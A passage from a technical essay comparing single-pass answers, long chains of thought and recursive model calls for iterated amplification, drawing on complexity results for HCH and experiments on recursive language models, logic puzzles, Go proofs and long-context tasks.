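| Levels below the root | Nodes | Tokens in all | Critical path, independent siblings | Critical path, third sibling needs the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 650 | 150 | 350 |
| 4 | 121 | 6,050 | 250 | 1,550 |
| 6 | 1,093 | 54,650 | 350 | 6,350 |
| 10 | 88,573 | 4,428,650 | 550 | 102,350 |

Because the model writes one token at a time, a single chain for the four-level tree takes 6,050 sequential forward passes, regardless of the dependencies between nodes. This takes about two minutes at 50 tokens per second. Separate calls would write just as many tokens, but if siblings are independent, they could run in parallel and finish in five seconds. The number of sequential passes in a chain therefore grows with the size of the tree even when its depth is small, as in Li and colleagues' circuit construction.

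### One level per round of amplification

In the first round of amplification, the model learns to imitate one person working alone. Each later round adds one level to the tree it imitates. If the model learned perfectly, then after x rounds it would give the same answers as a tree with x levels, so the 121-node tree, which has five levels, would take five rounds.

This correspondence assumes that H delegates several sub-questions in each round. If H could ask only one copy one question, x rounds would produce a line of x people. Other kinds of amplification, such as giving the model more and more facts, do not correspond to a tree.

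Christiano and colleagues see an advantage in letting the copies run one after another, because many tasks are hard to split into parallel parts. But those tasks are also the hardest to distil into a single pass. If H consults three copies of a 40-layer model in sequence, H's answer can depend on 120 successive layers of computation plus H's own reasoning, and the next model has to reproduce that answer with 40 layers.

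Hubinger notes that the model must considerably compress what its target does for training to be practical. This is easy in early rounds, when the answers need only a few of the model's layers, or when the task has a shallow procedure. But a single pass can solve only problems in TC0, so if TC0 is smaller than P, some trees of polynomial size can't be computed in one pass.

Once a model runs out of layers, its errors affect the next round, because H relies on several of its answers at once. If the model is right 90% of the time, its errors are independent, and H needs three correct answers, H will get all three only about 73% of the time. The next model then trains on H's wrong answers. Further rounds would probably not help much after this point.

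### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic tasks, using a hard-coded program in place of H. The program could split questions and combine answers. It could also ask primitive questions, such as where a permutation sends one element, and immediately receive the correct answer.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
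| Permutation powering | Where does a permutation send x after k applications? | Apply it about k/2 times, then about k/2 times again | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier variables? | Find the values of the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the group of linked points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for its label | 20,000 |
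| Wildcard search | What do the values of all strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Replace the first \* with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is y from x in a network of one-way links? | Find the first point on the way, then the distance from there | 24,000 |

Permutation powering shows most clearly how depth builds up. Let σ be the permutation and σ^k(x) the element reached from x after k applications. For k = 63, the program uses

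σ^63(x) = σ(σ^31(σ^31(x))).

The program calls one copy of the model to compute σ^31(x), calls another to apply σ^31 to the result, and then looks up σ once more itself. In a full tree, the copies would split 31 into 15 and 15, and so on down to 3, which the program can handle with three look-ups of its own. That tree has five levels and 31 nodes, but each second call needs the result of the first, so all 63 look-ups of σ lie on the critical path.

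The distilled model was a transformer with far fewer sequential steps. Six layers processed the facts defining σ, and three more processed the question by attending to the results. A small network then wrote the answer, which was only two tokens long for this task. The nine attention layers therefore had to replace up to 63 sequential look-ups.

Training began with permutations of eight elements, and the problems grew, up to 64 elements, whenever the model correctly predicted at least 85% of the answers in its training data. The model learned squares and cubes first and the powers from 32 to 63 last. On all five tasks, amplification worked and was at most modestly slower than training directly on correct answers. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only the thousands of program calls in the table. Amplification took about twice as much computation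 per question.

Christiano and colleagues do not report which procedure the network learned, but nine layers are enough in principle because composition is associative. The six layers that process the facts can work on all elements at once and build up higher powers from lower ones:

1. The first layer finds σ^2.
2. The second finds σ^3 and σ^4.
3. The third finds σ^8.
4. The fourth finds σ^12 and σ^16.
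5. The fifth finds σ^32.
6. The sixth finds σ^48.

Each of the three question layers then needs only one look-up. For k = 63, they apply σ^3, σ^12 and σ^48 in turn, since 3 + 12 + 48 = 63. The tree's depth of 63 came from how the program split the question, but the task can be done in nine steps. Success on this task is therefore weak evidence that distillation can compress trees whose steps must happen in order.

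Sequential assignments seem like a harder test in the worst case, because finding a variable's value from a list of definitions is a form of circuit evaluation, which probably has no shallow procedure. In the test problems, the first eight of the 64 variables received fixed values, and each later definition used two earlier variables chosen at random. A variable could depend on a sequence of 56 definitions, but random choices usually produce a much shorter one.

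Christiano and colleagues also stored every sub-question and answer from the program's work, which are the intermediate steps that a chain of thought would need. They used these transcripts to train the model that imitates H, but they trained the distilled model only on the original question and the final answer. A model could instead learn to write the whole transcript, although how to train it is a separate problem.

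### Call and return marks

To put a whole tree into one text, the model needs a way to mark where each sub-question begins and ends. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a format that does this. The paper starts from a recursive model, which opens a fresh context for each sub-question, runs the same network there and returns only the answer.

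The text in one such context is called a frame. The open frames form a stack, and the model reads only the top one, called the active frame. Two special tokens mark the start and end of a call, and two others mark the start and end of a return. When the model closes a call, the software puts a new frame containing the sub-question on the stack. When the model closes a return, the software removes the active frame and adds the answer to the frame below.

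The flattened chain consists of all the tokens in the order the model wrote them, including those from closed frames. The order is depth first, so the model finishes everything below one sub-question before it starts the next.

One of Yang and colleagues' examples is add(square(double(2)), 1), with all arithmetic modulo 10, so that only the last digit counts. In their format, the model works through it as follows:

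| Step | Text added to the chain | Active frame afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x := , then a call with square(double(2)) | square(double(2)) |
| 2 | x := , then a call with double(2) | double(2) |
| 3 | x := 2, then a return with 4 | square(double(2)), x := 4 |
| 4 | A return with 6, the last digit of 16 | add(square(double(2)), 1), x := 6 |
| 5 | y := 1, then a return with 7 | None, since 7 is the final answer |

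The three operations depend on each other, so the chain could not do them in any other order. Yang and colleagues also print the full trace of add(sum_of_squares(2, 3), double(4)), which takes 100 tokens and has up to four frames open at once. Squaring 2, squaring 3 and doubling 4 are independent, so separate calls could do all three at the same time, but the flattened chain writes them one after another.

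### Running the recursive model inside one chain

In the recursive model, software selects the active frame and hides everything else. An ordinary transformer that reads the whole chain has to find the active frame by itself. Yang and colleagues prove that it can do so with little overhead.

Let x be the chain so far, Π(x) its active frame, and g the function by which the recursive model picks its next token. For any transformer architecture with L layers and W learned parameters, there is another with L + O(1) layers and O(W) parameters that can compute

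f(x) = g(Π(x))

for every g that the original architecture can compute and every chain x that calls and returns can produce. Here, O(1) means a fixed number of extra layers and O(W) means at most a fixed multiple of W. Neither depends on how long the chain is or how deep the tree goes. Since f gives the same next token as g at every step, the ordinary transformer writes exactly the same chain as the recursive model.

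The proof builds the new network from the old one in four stages:

1. **Find the active frame.** At each position, the network counts the calls closed so far and subtracts the returns closed so far, which gives the current depth. The active frame is the one opened by the latest call that reached this depth. After step 3 of the example, the model has closed two calls and one return, so the depth is one. The latest call to reach depth one was square(double(2)).
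2. **Keep two versions of each token where necessary.** While the model is writing double(2) inside a call, these tokens belong to the frame for square. Once the call closes, they become the opening text of a new frame. The network therefore keeps one vector for each role.
3. **Restrict attention to the right frame.** If all normal attention scores lie between −Γ and Γ, subtracting 2Γ + 1 from the score of every token outside the frame puts it below every token inside. The scores inside the frame do not change, so attention selects the same token as it would in a separate context. If the frame ends in an unfinished call or return, the network searches that part and the rest of the frame separately, then takes the better match.
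4. **Write the next token.** The network selects the vector that matches the last token's current role and applies the original output step to it.

The first stage takes a constant number of layers because counting and finding the latest match both have known constant-depth constructions. In the third stage, each original layer becomes one larger layer containing a few copies of the old one, so the number of parameters grows only by a constant factor.

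Yang and colleagues assume that attention copies from a single position, choosing the latest one in a tie, and that feed-forward networks can multiply entries of their vectors. They also let the network number positions from the start of each frame instead of the start of the chain. The parameter count includes only learned parameters, so it excludes the masks and the mechanism for tracking frames, which are fixed parts of the architecture. A standard transformer would have to learn both. Like the earlier constructions, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist.

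Under these assumptions, one chain can recover all the serial depth of a tree of calls. For the 121-node tree, the four marks for each of the 120 calls add 480 tokens to the original 6,050. The chain must fit in the model's context, and a model given the whole chain may learn a different rule from one given only the active frame.

### Trees that no polynomial chain can match

A chain whose length is polynomial in the length of the question can solve only problems in P. The idealised tree HCH can have any number of levels, so it does not have this limit. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, worked out how much computational power the unlimited depth gives HCH. He models H as an algorithm that can solve any problem in P but nothing harder, and assumes the model H consults has unlimited computing power. A training scheme "accesses" a complexity class if, for every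 problem in the class, H has a strategy under which a perfectly trained model always gives the right answer.

Weak HCH, in which copies of H pass only questions and answers, can solve at least the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. H does this by simulating a Turing machine. Each copy receives a question containing the machine's current state and entire tape, carries out one step, and passes the new state and tape to the next copy. When the machine stops, the last copy answers "accept" or "reject", and each copy above passes this answer up.

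This tree is an unbranched line of people who each do a small job, and its power comes entirely from its length. A machine with polynomial memory can run for exponentially many steps, so the line can be exponentially long.

In a follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), Hubinger extended the result to EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Such a computation may use an exponentially long tape, which would not fit into a question. H therefore asks either for the machine's state and the symbol under its head after step i, or for the symbol j cells away from the head at that time. H can answer each question from the answers to two or three questions about step i − 1. The questions stay short because even very large values of i and j have few digits. A step number near 2^100, for example, has only 31 digits.

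In strong HCH, if messages can contain pointers to text stored elsewhere, H can work with a tape of any length, so the tree can solve every problem that a computer can decide. All these results are lower bounds.

The time hierarchy theorem implies that P is strictly smaller than EXP, so ideal weak HCH can solve some problems that no chain of polynomial length can. Most researchers also believe that P is smaller than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

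The strategy for EXP also shows how wasteful a tree can be. The number of nodes at least doubles with each step of the machine, so a computation of 100 steps needs more than 2^100 nodes, or about 10^30. Nearly all of them repeat questions, because 100 steps and some 200 possible distances from the head give only about 20,000 different ones. A chain could write each answer once and look it up when it needs it again. With Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, it could simulate the machine directly in about 100 tokens. A tree's size is therefore only an upper limit on the length of chain needed to replace it.

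The complexity classes describe how the resources needed to answer questions grow as the questions get longer, so we can infer little from them about what actual people can do. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* pointed out that a person can solve a small instance of a problem believed to lie outside P but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P.

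### Limits on any fast agent

One might reply that the gap between a chain and HCH does not matter, because any distilled agent fast enough to be useful has a similar limit. Another comment on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* makes the related argument that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, then none can behave like ideal HCH, so arguments that ideal HCH is safe do not establish that a real model is. Hubinger agreed that such arguments do not necessarily carry over to real models. He did not think this necessarily counted against amplification, but said amplification would need guarantees that also hold for imperfectly trained models.

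The reply is correct about unlimited trees. Keeping the calls when the model is in use would not remove the limit either. If the tree makes polynomially many calls and each takes polynomial time, an ordinary computer can run them one after another in polynomial time, so the whole system solves only problems in P, just like a chain. It is fairer to compare a chain with trees small enough to run in practice, and a chain can match those.

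But the same reply does not justify answering in a single pass, which has a much lower limit. A chain can reproduce a line of polynomially many people who each carry out one step of a Turing machine. A single pass cannot do this for every problem unless TC0 equals P.

A limit on running time also doesn't account for what training has stored in the weights. For example, amplification might take months to work out a general method for some type of problem, and the trained model could then apply it immediately. Stored knowledge can help with methods and facts that come up repeatedly, but it cannot cover every case, because the number of possible questions grows exponentially with their length. Complexity theorists do not expect networks of polynomial size to solve every problem in EXP, even with unlimited time to train the weights.

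With three sub-questions per node, each extra level of the tree triples the length of the chain, so in practice length is likely to matter long before the limit of P does.

### Answering at once, writing a chain or keeping the calls

After amplification, a developer can have the model answer at once, let it write out the tree in one chain, or let it keep calling copies of itself. For the 121-node tree, leaving out the call and return marks, these designs compare as follows:

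| Design | Tokens written | Forward passes in sequence | Problems solvable with a polynomial budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once, with one token | 1 | 1 | At most TC0 |
| Write a chain | 6,050 | 6,050 | P |
| Keep the calls | 6,050 | 250 to 6,050, depending on the siblings | P |

Answering at once takes by far the least compute, and it works when the task has a shallow procedure that training can find, as with permutation powering. When the steps depend on each other, the model has to write out intermediate results, and separate calls are no faster than a chain. Separate calls save time only when sibling subquestions are independent. In the best case for this tree, they finish about 24 times sooner than the chain, although they produce the same number of tokens.

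A developer can also combine the designs. After three rounds of amplification, a model with enough layers could answer, in a single pass, any question with two levels below it. It would need to write out only the top three levels of the 121-node tree, which have 13 nodes and take 650 tokens instead of 6,050. Each level the model learns to handle internally cuts the chain to about a third of its length. If the remaining siblings are independent, handling them in separate calls could reduce the critical path to 150 tokens.

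## What separate calls provide that one chain does not

When a model writes a whole tree into one chain, each forward pass reads a longer text than the last. The 121-node tree takes 6,530 tokens with its call and return marks, which fits easily into a current model's context, but a tree with ten levels below the root takes at least 4.4 million. With separate calls, the model writes just as many tokens in total, but no copy of it reads more than one question, its own working and the three answers it gets back.

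### Memory inside and outside the context

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) quantify the benefit of this saving in context. They study a recursive model, in which each call opens a fresh context and returns only its answer. The model's local space is the length of the longest context it reads at once, and its global space is the total length of all open contexts.

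Suppose each node in the ten-level tree needs a context of at most 200 tokens. At most 11 contexts are open at any time, one for each level, so the local space is 200 tokens and the global space is at most 2,200. For a single chain, both are about 4.4 million.

Local space is usually the tighter limit, because only the active context has to fit into the model's attention window. Software can keep suspended contexts in ordinary storage and reload them when a call returns. Short contexts also reduce the computation needed for attention. In the example, each new token attends to at most 200 others, so the whole tree needs about 900 million look-ups per attention head, compared with about 10 trillion for a single chain.

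The table shows what each design can compute if the active context can hold up to S tokens, where S is at least the input length n. It omits constant factors.

| Design | Problems within reach | If S can be any polynomial in n |
|---|---|---|
| One unbroken chain | All that take time S, and none that take much more than S² | P |
| One context with summaries, or calls nested to a fixed depth | All that need S cells of memory | PSPACE |
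| Calls nested to any depth | All that take time exponential in S | EXP |

An unbroken chain never erases anything, so the context length limits how many steps it can take. Regularly replacing the text with a summary removes that limit. The binary counter from the Turing-machine example needs only 31 cells of tape to count to a billion, but a chain that simulates it writes more than a billion tokens. With summaries, the model can write down the tape, work for a few steps, then keep only the new tape, so it needs a context only a few times as long as the tape.

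Summaries stop helping when the tape no longer fits in the context window, as can happen in a computation that runs for exponential time. Nested calls can handle even those computations. Yang, Srebro and Li describe recursion as strictly stronger than any method that works within one sequence. Recursion is provably stronger than an unbroken chain, because P is smaller than EXP, but its advantage over summaries depends on PSPACE being smaller than EXP, which is widely believed but unproved.

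More elaborate systems of agents cannot do better. Yang, Srebro and Li prove that an ordinary computer can simulate any such system in time exponential in L, provided that each call stores at most L symbols and the system's models and tools are not too powerful. The number of different questions that fit into L symbols is at most exponential in L, so the computer could work out each answer once and keep it in a table.

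### Reading a tape that nobody wrote down

The proof for nested calls resembles Hubinger's strategy for weak HCH. Each call concerns only a single moment in the machine's run, such as where the head was after t steps, and the model never writes out the tape.

For example, the model can find out what the binary counter has in cell 1 after five steps:

1. It asks where the head was after four steps. The answer is cell 2, so the fifth step did not change cell 1.
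2. It therefore asks what cell 1 contained after four steps.
3. The copy that receives this question asks where the head was after three steps. The answer is cell 1, so the fourth step wrote the symbol there.
4. The same copy asks for the machine's state and the symbol under the head after three steps. The answers are "carry" and 1, and the machine's table says that it then writes a 0.
5. The copy returns 0, and the first context returns 0 as well.

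Each context contains the input, one or two numbers and a few short answers. A step number up to 2^S has about S binary digits, so a context of n + S tokens, up to constant factors, is enough for a computation of 2^S steps.

As in Hubinger's tree, most calls repeat earlier questions. A question about step t can lead to four questions about step t − 1, so simulating 100 steps may take about 4^100, or 10^60, calls. Storing answers outside the contexts would avoid the repeated calls, but the basic recursive model doesn't do this. The depth of nested calls can also grow with the number of steps, so a billion-step computation could leave a billion suspended contexts in storage.

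The input also has to fit into the context of any call that reads it. Yang, Srebro and Li note that when a question depends on one sentence hidden in a very long document, recursion helps only if the model has some way to find that sentence.

### Logic puzzles and small Go boards

Yang, Srebro and Li tested the recursive model on satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list. In one puzzle, several scientists decide whether to join a project, under conditions such as "either Alice joins or Carol does not". The model opens a call in which Alice joins. If that call returns "No", the model opens another in which she does not join. If both return "No", the puzzle has no solution.

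They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on traces of this search. The training puzzles had up to 30 conditions, and the hard test puzzles had 31 to 50. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each difficulty. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained to use calls | 98 | 95 | 64 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 88.0 | 64.8 | 51.4 |
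| GPT-4o, prompted | 69.9 | 55.2 | 48.8 |

This is weak evidence that the separate calls themselves made the difference. The larger models received only a prompt, while the small one had trained on worked solutions. A single chain trained on the same solutions might have done as well. The score on the hard puzzles comes from 100 of them, so its margin of error is about nine points either way.

The second experiment makes a fairer comparison. The task is to decide whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in 4-by-4 Go. A solver proves each answer by search. It proves that a position is won by finding one move that leaves the opponent in a lost position, and that a position is lost by showing that every legal move leaves the opponent in a won position.

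Yang, Srebro and Li trained three small transformers from scratch on the same proofs, with the same architecture and number of updates. The first wrote each proof as an unbroken chain. The second also used a single context but replaced each finished part of the proof with its result. The third opened a separate context for each new position.

| Measure | Unbroken chain | One context with summaries | Separate contexts |
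|---|---|---|---|
| Every token of the proof predicted correctly | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| The same, on longer proofs than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Correct final answer | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Correct final answer with a valid proof | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Longest active context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

In the first two rows, the models had the correct proof up to the token they were predicting, while in the next two they had to write the whole proof. All three models usually gave the right answer, but in about 15% of all positions the unbroken chain reached it through an invalid proof. This is possible because the board is small and there are only two possible answers, so a model can guess or use a shortcut.

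Separate contexts helped most on long proofs. The chains averaged 6,956 tokens in this test, about ten times the training average of 677. The model with separate contexts used more of them, 316 on average instead of 35, but each was still short. It also wrote more in total than the chain model, about 9,900 tokens per proof.

### Inputs longer than any context

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system for inputs that do not fit into the context. The system, which differs from the recursive model despite the similar name, stores the user's text as a variable in a Python program and gives the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and how it begins. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and send pieces to further copies of a model. A loop in this code can start thousands of calls without the model writing out each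 one.

The tests ran the system with GPT-5, which could read up to 272,000 tokens at once, and used the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. Questions in BrowseComp-Plus require facts from several of 1,000 documents. Answers in OOLONG are totals that depend on nearly every line of the input, and questions in OOLONG-Pairs involve nearly every pair of lines. The scores are percentages.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 6–11 million tokens | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
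|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the text directly | 0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Text in a variable, no sub-calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Text in a variable, one level of sub-calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Text in a variable, up to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, where a program can find the relevant documents by searching for words, most of the gain came from keeping the text outside the context, and sub-calls added only a few points. Sub-calls made more difference on OOLONG, which requires judging the meaning of nearly every line, something keyword search does badly. Scores on OOLONG-Pairs rose the most with extra levels of sub-calls, but it has only 20 questions. On OOLONG, going from one level to three changed the result by one question in 50.

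Summaries failed completely on OOLONG-Pairs because nearly every detail of the input matters and a summary has to drop some. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Zhang and colleagues used the weaker GPT-5-nano to write the summaries to save money. Their system cost 99 cents per question on BrowseComp-Plus with one level of sub-calls. They estimate that just having GPT-5-mini read the input once would have cost between $1.50 and $2.75.

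### Familiar sub-problems in unfamiliar surroundings

A model may learn different things from separate calls than from one chain, even if the whole tree fits into one context. Yang and colleagues tested this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, using nested arithmetic expressions in their call-and-return format. They trained two six-layer transformers, each with about 11 million parameters, on the same calculations. One read the whole chain, and the other read only the active frame, which is the text of the current sub-problem.

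When the test and training expressions came from the same source, the two models ended up about equally good. The frame model needed fewer examples to reach high accuracy, but the chain model caught up as the number of examples grew towards 300,000.

This agrees with a standard bound from learning theory. Suppose that a learner always picks the shortest rule that fits its training data, and that the true rule takes k bits to describe. With m examples, the learned rule's error rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

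(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For a rule of 10,000 bits, a million examples and a δ of 1%, the bound is 0.69%. A transformer that reads the whole chain can find the active frame and then apply the recursive rule, but it needs more parameters by a constant factor. If that factor doubles the length of the rule, the bound rises to 1.39%, and returning it to 0.69% takes about twice as many examples.

The bound applies only to test questions of the same kind as the training questions, so Yang and colleagues also trained both models on calculations of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

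| Length of the calculation, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Active frame only | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1–1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 1.5–2 | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 2–2.5 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| 3–5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| More than 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

At twice the training length, the chain model did about as well as guessing a digit. The frame model lost accuracy only on much longer calculations, some of which contained longer frames than any in training. Excluding the calculations with those longer frames raises its score in the last row to 85.0%. The chain model also got steadily worse as calculations became more deeply nested than those in training, while the frame model remained accurate.

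These results do not show why the chain model failed. Both models learned a separate vector for each position in the text, and the chain model had little or no training on positions far beyond the 595th. Those untrained vectors could explain part of its collapse. The frame model rarely had this problem because positions restart in every frame.

### Shortcuts through the rest of the chain

Yang and colleagues suspected that the chain model also relied on text outside the current sub-problem, and planted shortcuts to find out. In one test, every expression had the form

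add(square(square(Z)), Y),

where Z is a nested expression with value z, and all arithmetic is modulo 10. In training, they chose Y so that the final answer always equalled z. If z is 3, for example, squaring twice gives 81, which becomes 1, so they set Y to 2 and the answer is 3. A model that reads the whole chain can skip the final addition and copy the 3 from where Z returned it.

The outermost frame receives only the 1, which does not determine z, because 1, 3, 7 and 9 all give 1 when squared twice. The frame model therefore has to learn to add. At test time, Yang and colleagues changed Y. If Y is 5, the correct answer is 6, but a model that copies z still answers 3.

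They built six such tests, with 300 test expressions each. Before they broke the link between signal and answer, the chain model got at least 99.7% right on every test and the frame model at least 90.3%. Afterwards, the percentages were:

| Signal that matched the answer in training | Frame model correct | Chain model correct | Chain model followed the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of Z | 87.3 | 7.0 | 92.7 |
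| A number used in an inner step | 86.0 | 0.3 | 99.3 |
| The sum of the first three inner results | 95.7 | 10.3 | 88.0 |
| The sum of the last three inner results | 99.7 | 1.0 | 79.7 |
| The sum of the positions at which inner results were 0 | 97.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 |
| Whether the answer stood at an even or odd position | 99.7 | 9.7 | 90.3 |

The chain model's mistakes mostly matched the planted signals, so it had learned the shortcuts. This is much stronger evidence than the length test, although ordinary training data may contain fewer or less convenient shortcuts.

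A theorem in the same paper explains why a preference for simple rules can make this worse. Suppose the chain model finds a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than any rule that fits it using only the active frame. Then the model must solve at least one training sub-problem inside the full chain but get it wrong when given that sub-problem alone. Otherwise, the same rule would work on the frames alone, and the shortest frame-only rule could not be longer.

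Such a failure would matter for iterated amplification because H asks sub-questions one at a time. A model trained only on flattened chains might answer a sub-question correctly in the middle of a familiar tree but fail when H asks the same question directly. A model whose input is only the active frame must give the same answer in both cases. But this consistency does not help with sub-problems that were absent from its training.

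The advantage comes from hiding text, which a single chain can also do. Yang, Srebro and Li note that an attention mask can restrict a model to the active frame during training. It is uncertain how large the effect would be in a large language model, which has been trained on most kinds of sub-problem in many contexts. A shortcut that works in only some of those contexts is less useful to learn.

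### Errors over many steps

If each step is correct with probability p and the errors are independent, all N steps are correct with probability p^N. At 99% per step, the 121-node tree is entirely correct about 30% of the time. For an even chance of completing all 88,573 nodes of the ten-level tree without a mistake, the model could average only one error in about 128,000 steps.

Small differences in the error rate therefore have large effects in long computations. In the Go experiment, the chain model predicted 1.0% of the long proofs perfectly, while the model with separate contexts predicted 38.5% perfectly. If all tokens were equally hard and all proofs had the average length, these scores would correspond to error rates of about 0.07% and 0.01% per token.

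Errors multiply in the same way whether a model writes one chain or uses separate calls. Yang, Srebro and Li argue that separate calls still offer some protection, because each call discards its working, including any mistakes in it, when it returns. A false start that the model later corrects therefore cannot affect the parent call or the next sub-question. But the call still passes on a wrong answer, and they did not measure how much this protection helps.

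Separate calls also make it easy to repeat a single step. The software can send the same short question to several copies of the model and take the majority answer. Under the table's assumptions, each copy is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a step fails when more than half of the copies are wrong.

| Copies per step | Chance that a step fails | All 121 steps correct | All 88,573 steps correct |
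|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 96% | Practically 0 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.9% | 42% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 99.996% | 97% |

Each additional pair of copies makes a step about 30 times less likely to fail, so the number of copies per step needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of steps. Voting on the final answers of complete runs works much less well, because in the larger tree almost every run contains at least one mistake.

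One could also repeat the steps of a single chain, but each repetition would have to process the whole chain up to that point. The repetitions would also build on the same earlier mistakes, so they would be more likely to go wrong together.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that errors are independent. If a question misleads most copies into the same wrong answer, voting makes that answer more certain. Voting also requires answers that software can compare, such as numbers or game moves. It cannot fix a bad decomposition, since the copies may all correctly answer the wrong sub-question.

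Deeper nesting can even reduce accuracy if the model often makes mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues ran their system with Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion parameters, it scored 48.0% on OOLONG with one level of sub-calls but 26.0% with two. They attribute such losses to syntax errors in the model's code, which often ruined the output. With deeper nesting, the sub-calls also had to write code and made the same errors. GPT-5 made far fewer of these errors.

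### Information that does not cross a call

A fresh context leaves out useful text as well as distracting text. In the basic recursive model, the child's context does not include the original problem unless the parent copies it into the question. When the answer comes back, the parent's context no longer includes the question.

For the logic puzzles, Yang, Srebro and Li had to put the full puzzle at the top of every context and keep each sub-question next to its answer. Without the sub-question, the parent call would receive only a "No", with nothing to show which choice for Alice had failed. Repeating the full puzzle makes every context longer, which uses up part of the memory that separate calls are supposed to save.

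Yang and colleagues ran into another form of the same problem. In some early versions of their shortcut tests, the parent's context did not contain enough information to decide which child's answer to return. The frame model could then fail even without a misleading signal, so they left these versions out of the final tests.

One chain keeps all earlier work available, so the model can use a fact from the first sub-question when it reaches the third, without having planned to. With separate calls, someone has to decide in advance what information the third call should receive, and the first call has to identify the fact as worth reporting. This is especially hard when the best way to split a problem becomes clear only after some work on it.

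Zhang and colleagues found that whether separate calls help can depend on how the problem is split. They tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of parts that depend on each other. The model solved 38.7% when answering directly and 50.6% with their system, but its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% on the mathematics problems and from 40.4% to 11.0% on computer science. Hints about how to split the problems raised these two scores to 32.0% and 46.0%, and the overall score to 65.6%. The system could also run ordinary Python code, which may explain much of its gain on chess and logic problems.

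### One long chain against many short ones

Separate calls add serial depth only if some of them take other calls' answers as input. Asking a thousand copies of a model the same question and taking a vote makes the result more reliable, but no copy can use another's output. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares such a vote among short chains with a single long chain.

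Mirtaheri and colleagues study a task in which the model is given a network with two disconnected parts, along with a starting point and two possible destinations. Exactly one destination is in the same part as the starting point, and the model has to say which. One chain of polynomial length can solve this by searching outward from the starting point. They prove that if TC0 does not contain all of L, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length is barely more accurate than random guessing.

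By the circuit bounds on transformers, a chain of constant length stays within TC0, like a single forward pass. Polynomially many such chains correspond to polynomially many circuits side by side, and a majority gate can count their votes. The whole procedure is therefore still a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size.

This result covers only chains of constant length. For longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model in which each step can look up the neighbours of one point. Suppose the network consists of two separate paths of L links each, and the starting point is at one end of a path. A chain of L − 1 look-ups always finds the answer. A chain of at most (L − 2)/2 look-ups has exactly a one-half chance of being right, no matter which points it looks up.

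Such a chain might be too short to reach the destination at all, so the analysis also covers networks with a series of junctions, where a short and a long path both lead from one junction to the next. A chain can then be long enough for the shortest route but still fail, because it has no way to identify the shorter path at a junction. If it is too short to allow for wrong guesses, its advantage over a coin toss shrinks exponentially with the number of junctions, so a vote needs exponentially many chains. That transformers behave like this model is only a heuristic assumption.

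Experiments with small transformers fit the assumption well. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained four-layer models on networks with five junctions, each with a path leading to a dead end. A model that learned to write out a full search, including its wrong turns, found a valid route every time. A model trained only on shortest routes found none when tested with one chain per network. It could not compute far enough ahead to choose the right path, and it had not learned how to continue after a wrong turn.

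When the researchers let the shortest-route models try repeatedly, their success rate matched that of random choices at the junctions. There are three possible paths at the first junction and four at each later one, so with d junctions the chance of taking the shortest route is

1 / (3 × 4^(d−1)).

With five junctions, a short chain has a 1 in 768 chance of finding a valid route. If a checker recognises valid routes and the model guesses the answer when no chain finds one, reaching 95% accuracy takes about 1,770 short chains. Each additional junction multiplies that number by four, while the full search grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

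Three open language models with about 32 billion parameters each showed the same pattern on networks with fewer junctions. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, partly because they described their plan first. Voting over many chains helped very little until the chains passed that length.

These short chains all attempted the whole question, whereas the calls in a decomposition tree answer different sub-questions and pass their results upwards. Each level of the tree adds depth, but every call within a level still needs enough tokens to finish its own part. If a sub-question has no shallow solution and no useful decomposition, extra calls cannot make up for a chain that is too short.

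## Training a model to do its serial work in tokens

A long enough chain of thought gives a model the serial depth it needs, but the model still has to learn what to write. The constructions for circuits and Turing machines set every weight by hand. Training instead uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error on the examples. It can miss suitable weights if no small step towards them noticeably reduces the error.

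### Learning parity from answers alone

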